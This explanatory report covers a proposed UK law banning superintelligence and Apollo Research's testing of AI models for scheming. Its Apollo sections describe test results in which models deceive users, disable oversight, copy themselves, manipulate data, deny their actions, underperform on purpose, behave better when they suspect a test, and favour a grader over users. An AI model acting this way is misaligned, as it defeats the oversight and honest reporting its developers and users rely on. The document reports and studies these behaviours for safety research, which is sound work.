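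The precursor rules would apply to AI systems well short of superintelligence. Under the draft, any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as facilitating superintelligence. A company that deliberately trained an AI agent to get better at breaking into networks without human help could commit the main offence, even if the agent was bad at everything else. A company that improved the skill by accident would not automatically be guilty, but a court would presume that its work had created a substantial risk, and would then ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead.

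Developers would also have to follow precautions that the Home Secretary prescribed, such as filtering training data and making sure training never rewarded a forbidden skill. Ministers would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduced the danger and why it was no more restrictive than necessary, and revisit this explanation at least every six months.

To enforce these rules, the Home Secretary could require large suppliers of computing power to record who used it, how much and for what. Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems without letting the company watch. Ministers could suspend an activity they reasonably believed to be breaking the law. They could also issue an emergency direction to a company that had broken no rule if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level of skill. A direction could last six months, and ministers could renew it after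 giving Parliament their reasons. The draft also provides for whistleblower protection and for leniency towards companies that report their own accidents.

The draft law might expose safety testers to prosecution. AISI and some of London's independent firms try to get the best performance out of a model, which can involve building tools that make it a more effective hacker. The draft has no exemption for safety research, and it rules out the defence that the work was incidental to research with another purpose. A court might decide that a tester was measuring a skill rather than improving it, but a small firm would be unwise to rely on that when the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

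### The second reading that didn't happen

Sobel introduced the bill under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue. Sobel told MPs that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that nobody commanded, and argued that his bill would force the government to reckon with the threat.

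Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because the people who signed it endorsed a particular bill.

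The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due in the Commons on Friday 13 November, but UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it twelfth of 28 private members' bills that day. MPs normally have five hours for these bills and often spend most of that time on the first one or two. When time runs out, a single MP can stop any of the rest by objecting.

MPs almost certainly never debated Sobel's bill. Six days after the bill's 13 November date, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead what *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described as the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. It would not have been the first if MPs had debated Sobel's bill on the 13th. The UK Parliament calendar for Friday 4 December lists several of the other bills from 13 November but not Sobel's. A bill in this position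 has not formally failed, since its sponsor can choose another date, but it would again have to wait behind others.

Lake's debate was perhaps more useful to the campaign than another place in that queue. He planned to ask the government to limit "runaway machine intelligence", set binding rules for the most powerful systems, and lead on an international agreement.

### The government's reply

In a written answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan acknowledged a lot of uncertainty about superintelligence but wrote that its possible development "must be taken seriously". When Sobel's bill appeared, the government replied that the bill was not the right approach and that it was instead "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

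At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He saw no point in passing a bill "for the sake of doing a bill".

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer may train a model in Britain on material that it owns or has licensed, though licensing enough material is expensive. Training on other people's work without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be a crime.

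The closest thing to a court test was the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes image generators. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain. A developer can therefore avoid the supposed ban by training abroad. Copyright is also a strange way to prevent a catastrophe, because it depends on whose books went into a model, regardless of what the model can do. A company with enough licensed text could build superintelligence without infringing copyright.

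The point about data centres is stronger, at least for now. But an electricity shortage is not a legal prohibition, and the government has been trying to get more data centres built.

The prime minister, Burnham, sounded much more like the campaigners when he spoke to a committee of MPs on 30 November. He said AI might be close to being able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He called this a tipping point and wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also proposed that the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those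 risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals.

The danger Burnham described is almost exactly what ControlAI's draft calls an accelerant. The draft would make it a crime to automate AI research, whereas his guardrails would let the research continue under supervision. Those guardrails would work only if supervisors could reliably spot a dangerous system and stop it in time, which ControlAI doubts. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) also questioned whether Burnham would keep to his timetable, given how he had governed in his first four months.

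### Why ban it?

Nobody knows how to control superintelligence. If it could improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to switch it off, its makers might not be able to correct a mistake. Individual companies can't solve this by holding back, because a competitor could carry on. Supporters add that specialised AI could provide most of the benefits people want, such as new medicines, without this risk.

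A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, compared superintelligence with the first atomic bomb. Before the first test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that it would not. No one can do a similar calculation for superintelligence. The commentary also argued that a nuclear weapon is only an instrument, which cannot replicate itself or refuse to be dismantled.

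The comparison shows how little is known. It doesn't show that disaster is likely, because the physicists had a well-tested theory to calculate with and AI researchers don't. But even a fairly small chance of human extinction could be enough reason to support a ban, especially for someone who doubts that superintelligence would bring benefits that narrower systems can't.

Some opponents of a ban accept that the danger is real but expect small failures to come first, which is also the hope behind CLTR's incident reporting. AI agents have breached government systems in Australia and the United States. Those breaches show that developers do not fully control even their current systems, but they were not catastrophic, so developers had a chance to learn from them.

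Supporters also argue that Britain has regulated a technology early before. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), a speaker recalled Mary Warnock's 1980s committee on fertility treatment. The committee proposed banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days old, when scientists could not yet keep embryos alive in the laboratory for nearly that long. Other countries later adopted the same limit. That rule was easier to make than a ban on superintelligence, though, because an embryo's age is simple to measure and few companies stood to make large profits by breaking the limit.

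### Can a law define it?

A criminal law needs to let people know in advance what they must not do. "Superintelligence" is hard to define clearly enough for this, because no example exists and developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. The draft's definition also includes whether a system could defeat the police. That depends partly on how good the police are, so the same model might be legal one year and illegal the next.

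The precursor rules are much easier to apply, since evaluators already measure how well a model hacks. But they also cover AI that people use today. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raised this objection to a similar American bill, arguing that, by its sponsors' own account, AI already in use had the traits they wanted to ban. The objection applies less to the British draft in one respect, because the skills rule concerns work that materially improves a skill, so merely running an existing model with that skill would not break it. The rule could still make the next version of an ordinary product illegal.

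ControlAI might reply that this is intended. If systems become dangerous gradually, a law that applies only once the danger is unmistakable will come too late, and courts often rely on expert evidence to apply broad terms such as "reckless". The reply is reasonable, but it means MPs would be voting to slow down much of the AI industry as well as to ban a hypothetical machine, as the bill's title says.

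### Could anyone enforce it?

Computing power is a sensible thing to monitor because training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town and are hard to hide. Monitoring gets harder as developers get the same ability from fewer chips and improve models after training by giving them better tools.

Controlling skills would be harder still, because dangerous and useful abilities are often the same. An AI agent that learns to find and fix software flaws also learns to find flaws that an attacker could exploit. To address this, the draft would require developers to identify abilities that carry over into a forbidden skill. They might then have to hold back programming tools, which are among the most profitable AI products. Someone who expects extinction would consider this a minor loss, but a government hoping that AI will make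 the economy grow probably would not.

*Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by the policy writer Oli Ritchie, proposes a less drastic law that would require developers to test powerful models before releasing them. It would build on principles that most frontier companies accepted voluntarily at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Mandatory testing would meet the call for binding regulation that ControlAI's 125 supporters signed. It would not satisfy ControlAI itself, because a model can be dangerous inside the company before release, and a developer can learn from a test that a system is out of control but still have no way to regain control.

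### A ban in one country

The draft applies only when a substantial part of an activity takes place in Britain. Google DeepMind would be the most obvious target, because its researchers in London could fall under the ban even if the company trained its models in American data centres. It could respond by moving those researchers abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic could continue working in San Francisco, and the ban would not protect Britain if one of them lost control of a superintelligence.

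ControlAI's draft would oblige ministers to seek a worldwide ban in addition to the British one, with inspections and measures to induce other countries to join. Ministers would also have to hold at least two ministerial meetings a year on the subject. In December 2025 Sobel argued that Britain was well placed to lead the negotiations because it had founded the first AI Security Institute, which other countries had copied. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a peer also asked the government to prevent superintelligence at home while championing an international agreement.

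If Narayan is right that Britain couldn't build superintelligence anyway, Britain would lose little by banning it, so there is less reason to oppose a ban. But other governments would also be less impressed by a country that had given up something it could not have. A British ban would influence them more if it required a visible sacrifice, for instance by restricting DeepMind, but ministers would find that kind of ban hardest to accept.

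Much therefore depends on the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Campaigners have found allies there in Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described the British and American bills as responses to the same fear of AI escaping human control. Pinsent Masons thought the American bill unlikely to get far because President Trump's administration and the Republican majority in Congress wanted faster AI development.

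## How Apollo Research tests AI models for deception

ControlAI's bill would need inspectors who could tell when an AI system was becoming dangerous, which is hardest when the system hides the signs. Apollo Research has been testing models for this kind of scheming since 2023. It has found that several leading models will deceive people in artificial situations, and that training can make such deception much rarer in tests. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good results have become harder to trust. Apollo now puts more effort into understanding how training produces deception, and wants developers to let evaluators work inside their companies.

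### How a deception test works

Apollo's first prominent test simulated share trading. Apollo built it for Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit to show that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive its user. The BBC and Bloomberg covered it, according to Apollo Research (2024), and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio cited it in a statement to a US Senate forum.

A test built on a trading scenario could work like this:

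1. The model gets a realistic job, such as managing a company's investments, with simulated tools for reading messages, placing trades and reporting to a manager.
2. The testers give it a reason to deceive. The company is losing money, and a message arrives with a tip that would be profitable but illegal to use.
3. Software records every trade and message, along with any reasoning the model writes before it acts. A model that uses the tip and admits it has broken the rules without deceiving anyone. A model that uses the tip and gives the manager a different explanation has deceived.
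4. The testers repeat the scenario many times, because language models choose their words partly at random and a single lie could be a fluke.
5. They run it again without the tip or the pressure. If the model's reports are just as inaccurate, it is probably careless rather than deceptive.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used the last two steps in a joint study by Apollo and OpenAI. In one experiment, a model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The researchers had already given copies of the model opposite beliefs about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work in training. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

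| Version of the model | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The task never changed, so the differences show how much the beliefs mattered. Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, so chance would rarely move it by more than about six points. With only 20 runs per condition, chance could easily have produced the 16-point difference.

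### The first tests of frontier models

In August 2024 Apollo judged that OpenAI's GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. GPT-4o could reason well about other people's beliefs when it answered questions, but was much weaker at this when it had to act. A month later Apollo found that OpenAI's o1-preview had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming. The model sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims during a test, and altered data to make its actions look better.

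Apollo's best-known study, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, followed in December 2024. "In-context" means that the model gets its goal, and learns that it conflicts with what others want, from the material it is given rather than from training. Apollo tested six frontier models and found that several could scheme when "strongly nudged" to pursue a goal, according to its *Scheming research* page.

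Apollo concluded that OpenAI's o1, like some other models, could do basic scheming and that o1 used it as a strategy. Its test scenarios gave o1 opportunities to switch off oversight, copy itself elsewhere or manipulate data. Apollo then asked follow-up questions to check whether o1 would deny what it had done.

These results show that the models could work out that deception would serve a goal, and act on it. Because of the nudge, they are weak evidence about how often a model would deceive someone who simply wanted help with a spreadsheet. Apollo later reported that its tests for the "precursors" of scheming, the simpler abilities that scheming seems to require, had poorly predicted how models did in the full scenarios. This suggested that testers couldn't rely on simple tests of separate skills.

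### Training models not to scheme

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tried to train the behaviour away. They measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Before the training, they found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

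The researchers then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to report any violations. If the model could not follow them, it was supposed to refuse the task and tell a human why. The researchers wanted the model to avoid deception because of the principles, rather than because it had learned which lies were punished.

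OpenAI did most of the training, while Apollo led the evaluation and analysis and built training environments. To check whether the lesson carried over to new situations, they used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training material. The share of covert actions fell sharply:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
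| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in OpenAI's test of realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

For o3, the rate fell from about one run in eight to one in 250, though some of the remaining failures were serious. The improvement was much smaller in the realistic chats, where a typical deception was a false claim to have fixed a user's code. OpenAI measured the chats differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and it didn't fully understand why the improvements differed. One possible reason was that models recognised the scheming tests as tests.

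### When the model knows it is a test

Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of situations it takes to be real and never in situations it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the tests, its measured rate is 8%. If training then makes it recognise 90% of them, the measured rate drops to 1%, even though its behaviour in real use is unchanged.

Models' awareness that they might be in a test probably contributed to the results of the 2025 study. When the researchers removed a model's written reasoning that it might be in a test and let it continue, covert actions increased. When they inserted such reasoning into other cases, covert actions decreased. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said in his 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the anti-scheming training also made models mention testing more often, at least twice as often in some cases.

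Evaluation awareness is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Even if a model never acted covertly when it suspected a test, it would have to suspect a test in about 97% of cases to bring o3's rate of covert actions down from 13% to 0.4%. The experiments with edited reasoning also suggest that suspicion reduces covert actions without eliminating them. Nobody can say how much of the improvement was real, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

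The problem of models recognizing tests grew quickly. In early 2025, Apollo noticed that Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being tested in 1% or 2% of cases. For one OpenAI model, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and had nothing to do with scheming. In the 2025 study, the researchers removed every example that mentioned testing from an early stage of the anti-scheming training, but the models still became more aware of tests as training went on. Hobbhahn concluded that other developers should expect the same from this kind of training.

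Apollo therefore has to spend much longer making its scenarios believable, which is harder than making them realistic. Models are often wrong about the current date, so a correct date can look suspicious to them. In one scenario, Apollo tried to persuade o4-mini that it was dealing with its successor. The model insisted that the next system had to be GPT-5 and did not believe that a model called o4 existed, so Apollo had to redesign the whole scenario.

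Another approach is to interfere with the model's internal activity. Hobbhahn described how Anthropic had suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if it had been behaving well because it suspected a test. But Hobbhahn worried that any remedy might only stop models from writing about their suspicions. Testers would then lose their main warning that a result was unreliable.

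### Assessments for system cards

When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Apollo's list of its contributions has 16 entries from August 2024 to July 2026: twelve for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Here are some of the later ones:

| Date | Model | Apollo's main conclusion |
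|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, early version | More strategic deception than in any frontier model Apollo had studied before |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some deliberate underperformance, and strong evaluation awareness |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Near-perfect scores on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No formal assessment |
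| May 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | The highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models used for comparison |

Apollo advised against releasing the early version of Claude Opus 4. This version was from partway through development, so Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem before launch. Outside testing is most useful when the developer can still act on the results.

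Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its list gives no reason, but evaluation awareness is an obvious possible one, since it was already strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months earlier. If testers can't tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes the test, giving no verdict is more honest than giving a reassuring one. But the public then knows less about a model that many people will use.

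Apollo's verdicts have become less reassuring. In late 2025 it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 were probably not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported only that it had found no evidence of substantially greater risk than in earlier or comparable models. Such comparisons can miss a gradual increase in risk. If five successive models were each 10% riskier than the one before, no single step would look alarming, but the fifth would be about 60% riskier than the model that preceded the first.

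The near-perfect scores of GPT-5.3-Codex raise a different problem, because a test that a model has almost mastered can't show how much better the next model is. The scores measured ability, so they don't show that the model was inclined to sabotage research, but Apollo could no longer assume that a model would be too incompetent to do so if it tried.

### Does the model follow its user or its grader?

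The promise-breaking experiment was part of a larger attempt to find out why models behave well. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes that the model learns to do what people want. It might instead learn to work out what the grader will score highly, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking.

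A reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. They behave differently when the grader makes a mistake or when nobody is grading. A reward-seeking model isn't necessarily scheming, since it may have no hidden plan beyond getting a good score. But it could pass every safety test only because passing is rewarded.

To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts, memos and news articles, that described the grader's preferences as established fact. The documents didn't describe any AI system acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't copy such behaviour. Stating the preferences in the prompt would not have worked well, because the model might have disbelieved the claim or taken it as a sign of a test.

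In early attempts, a model that learned that the grader liked one style of code often inferred that users liked it too, so a change in its behaviour could have been an honest attempt to please users. The researchers solved this by implanting beliefs that the grader and users had opposite preferences. One copy of the model was given the belief that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, and another copy was given the reverse. If the code followed the grader's supposed preference in both copies, the model was favouring the grader over users.

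They measured the effect by comparing odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the promise experiment, the late version's odds of breaking its promise were about 6.7 to 1 with one belief and 0.1 to 1 with the other, so the belief multiplied the odds by nearly 70. In the early version, the belief roughly doubled the odds. Odds are useful because a percentage that starts near 0 or 100 may change little even when a belief has a strong effect.

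The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different points in one training run. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law as training went on. Its choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This suggests that training increased the grader's influence in particular, rather than making the model more responsive to documents in general, although the trend was much stronger in some evaluations than in others.

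They had checked the method beforehand on models whose preferences they knew, having trained each to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time. They then tried it on versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests for a higher score. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

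The saved versions of o3 had received no safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed its behaviour little. The much larger effect came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty, which made it honest in 91% of runs. This is still worrying, because a model that keeps its promises only when it thinks honesty earns a better score can't be relied on when nobody is scoring it.

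Evaluation awareness can affect this method too. In one case, GPT-5.5 identified the conflict between the grader and the users as a test and sided with the users.

### From testing models to predicting them

By May 2026, Apollo had made evaluations its second priority. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that testing today's models can't reveal what the next generation will do. Apollo now focuses on whether future models will have unintended preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. It expects both problems to get worse as developers train models on longer tasks and the models become more aware of their situation.

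A forecast of this kind needs a theory of how training spreads unintended habits. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user. Half the answers are correct. Forty follow the hint, and 30 of those are correct. Training makes every correct answer 20% more likely and every wrong answer 20% less likely. Answers that follow the hint then rise from 40 in 100 to 44, because the 30 correct ones become 36 and the 10 wrong ones become 8. The habit spread because it often appeared in correct answers, even though the grader never rewarded following hints.

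The rise of four points equals the covariance between the habit and the change in each answer's probability, which measures how much the two vary together. Biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average in a population. In the University of Cambridge paper *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) tested the equation on a small language model. They rewarded the model only for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions, but gave it hints that were right a fixed proportion of the time. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time eventually followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The equation closely tracked this change.

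On 3 December 2026, Apollo published Trait Selection Decomposition, its own framework for measuring such training pressures. Teun van der Weij led the work, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an American safety nonprofit. Apollo's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents the measurements as a shared basis for a debate that has relied mostly on qualitative arguments. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

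The reasoning is that a trick suited to one kind of task raises a model's score only on that kind of task, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking can be very rare at the start of training and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. If this holds for real models, it is a problem for developers, because they also use varied training to make models more useful.

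The calculation in the Cambridge paper accounts only for changes that have already happened, because it uses each answer's probability both before and after a training step. To predict a future model's habits, researchers would also need to know which answers its training will favour. The theory is of little help with behaviour that first emerges in a more capable model, because a habit that never appears in the model's answers can't spread in this way.

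### Are the tests artificial?

The most obvious objection to Apollo's work is that its scenarios are contrived. If testers write a story that includes a motive for deception, an opportunity and an urgent goal, it isn't surprising that a model deceives. Few real users create such situations. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that the models people were using had little opportunity to scheme in seriously harmful ways, and that it had no evidence they would suddenly start doing so.

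Apollo accepts much of this. It describes the tests in the 2025 study as stress tests in non-typical environments, and it disclosed the strong nudge in the 2024 study. It argues that such tests can reveal a danger before models have many chances to do harm. Developers are giving AI agents longer tasks and more access, so a situation that looks contrived now may be ordinary a year later. Apollo also wants to use everything from quick checks to fully realistic scenarios, to separate patterns common to many models from the quirks of one.

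That is a good defence of the tests as evidence of what models can do, but a much weaker defence of the percentages. The 13% rate depends on which scenarios the researchers chose, and has no direct connection to how often o3 deceived its users. The fall to 0.4% is more informative, because both figures come from the same set of tests. CLTR's collection of incidents comes from ordinary use, but it can't provide a rate.

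Others object to describing models with words such as "deceive", "promise" and "believe", which were made to describe people. A language model that lies to its manager in a trading scenario may just be continuing a familiar kind of story about a trader under pressure. This objection is close to Conjecture's view of models as simulators.

Apollo's better studies avoid much of the difficulty by defining their terms through behaviour. A covert action is a deliberate distortion of relevant information, and reward-seeking is how much a model's behaviour changes when its belief about the grader changes. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as behaviour on a particular set of tasks rather than a fixed trait. The reported percentages don't depend on whether anyone calls the model dishonest. Deciding whether a distortion is deliberate still requires a judgement about the model's reasoning,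 though, and the researchers usually base that judgement on what the model wrote, which may not match how it reached its decision.

Apollo is less careful when it addresses politicians. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, described scheming models as ones that "knowingly deceive humans to pursue their own goals". Apollo's experiments only partly support this. In the 2024 study, the testers nudged the models strongly towards a goal, so it is a stretch to call the goal the model's own. The practical danger doesn't depend on the wording, since a false report about a company's finances does the same damage whether the model is really lying or only imitating a liar.

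Apollo has since adopted a narrower definition of "scheming" for some of its work, partly because people were using the word for many different things. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) examines only whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. The narrower definition makes a claim about scheming easier to disprove but excludes ordinary lies to users.

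### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026, Apollo Research called on developers to host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic was arranging to do with Faculty. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

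Timing is part of the argument because developers use their own models internally, often long before release, and a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor during that period. Safety also depends on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors every use of a model and how staff react to a warning.

Evaluation awareness strengthens the case for embedding evaluators in AI companies. An embedded evaluator can examine records of work a model has already done for the company's engineers, so the evaluator doesn't have to convince the model that an invented task is real.

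Apollo proposes that evaluators check four claims, all of which a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- If the model had reasoned about it, someone would have noticed.

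An evaluator who finds no sign of subversion in a million records learns very little if the model can plan without writing anything suspicious. Researchers can't yet read a model's internal activity well enough to rule out such hidden planning, so Apollo wants developers to keep models' written reasoning legible.

Although a developer's own staff know far more than any outsider about how its models were trained, Apollo Research argues that looking for scheming takes different expertise from building models. It also argues that an outside group can develop this expertise once and use it at several companies. That reuse is possible only if more than one developer lets evaluators in. An outside group can also study confidential material and publish only its conclusion.

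Others also made the case. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in the same month, recommends that assessments be continuous, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that they have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators have full editorial control and be free to explain where they disagree with each other or with the company.

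Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI is more limited. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate the four claims, with agreed limits on the team's access. OpenAI has promised the team training data, unreleased models, records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, and conversations with researchers.

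The team will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on the remaining claims. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information, including evidence for the team's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The team can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, the team can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

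Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. The evaluators' right to describe what they were not allowed to see or publish partly makes up for this, because it lets readers judge how far to trust the reports. But it can't replace the missing evidence, and an evaluator may not know what to ask for.

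Apollo also has to stay on good enough terms with OpenAI to be invited back. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) forbids payment that depends on the result of an evaluation and bars staff from evaluating any company in which they have a financial interest. These rules remove the most obvious incentives to be lenient, but a developer can still decline to renew a contract.

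Even a frank report may have little effect on what a developer does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned, six weeks before the agreement with OpenAI, that embedded evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on a developer's decisions. The problem Apollo found in the early version of Claude Opus 4 was easier to act on, because Anthropic was still changing the model. An embedded team might report that the training itself rewards deception, and acting on that could mean repeating months of expensive work while competitors carried on.

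## How Apollo Research became a company

Apollo Research was a project hosted by a charity for its first two and a half years and became a company in January 2026. Its founders had discussed the possibility in their 2023 launch post on the EA Forum. They wrote that philanthropic or public money would ideally pay for everything, because trying to maximise profits from testing AI would create "obvious perverse incentives". But they said they might still choose a limited for-profit form, depending on how much donors would give and whether Apollo could find a product that both sold and made AI safer.

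### Starting on grants

Marius Hobbhahn led the London team of eight. Lee Sharkey, who came from Conjecture, directed research strategy, and Chris Akin ran operations. The team had enough money to begin, but was about $1.4 million short for the first year and paid less than competing employers. They put off hiring until they could close the gap.

In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 for start-up costs, slightly more than the shortfall. It later recommended another $2,178,700 for general support, bringing the total to about $3.7 million.

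As a nonprofit, Apollo Research already earned money from contracts with governments and frontier developers and received gifts from many foundations, according to its *18-month update* (2024). It had hired five people in six months and kept about nine months' spending in reserve. But it lacked donors who would commit $1 million or more on a recurring basis, and its leaders spent so much time raising money that their research and management suffered.

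Apollo stayed with its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, much longer than the 6 to 12 months it had planned. In late 2024 the new Apollo Research AI Foundation gained nonprofit status in the United States. Apollo expected to leave its sponsor early the next year, but it left only when it became a company.

### The end of the interpretability team

Interpretability was half of Apollo's original research plan. The founders expected sufficiently capable models to eventually fool every behavioural test, so testers would need to look inside the models. By December 2024 Sharkey's team was trying to split a network's parameters, the numbers set by training, into simple parts that each do one job. The method had shown some promise on toy models. Apollo wanted to become a major centre for interpretability outside the frontier developers, and was looking for a large funder to support this.

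Within a year the team was gone. Apollo Research stated in its job advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025) that it was not hiring for interpretability. Sharkey and two other founding members, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, had moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, where they continued the work on parameters. Nix Goldowsky-Dill, who had studied how to detect deception from a model's internal activity, was by then on Apollo's evaluations team.

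Apollo gave up much of its interpretability work shortly before evaluation awareness became a serious problem for its behavioural tests. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's outside assessors, may partly make up for this loss, since according to Mowshowitz it will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI.

### The conversion

Apollo Research announced the change on 20 January 2026. It wrote that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. It thought safety tools were far behind the models they were meant to control, and that catching up would take a much larger organisation. It also expected safety for frontier AI to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

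Apollo had to move its work into the new company. A nonprofit's assets must serve its stated purpose, so its leaders can't simply give its software to a business with shareholders. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the company paid the nonprofit that amount. This was a sensible procedure, but Apollo didn't publish the price or the firm's name, so outsiders can't check whether the nonprofit got a fair deal. Such a valuation would also normally leave out the staff's experience and relationships with developers, which donors had helped fund and which may be worth more than the software.

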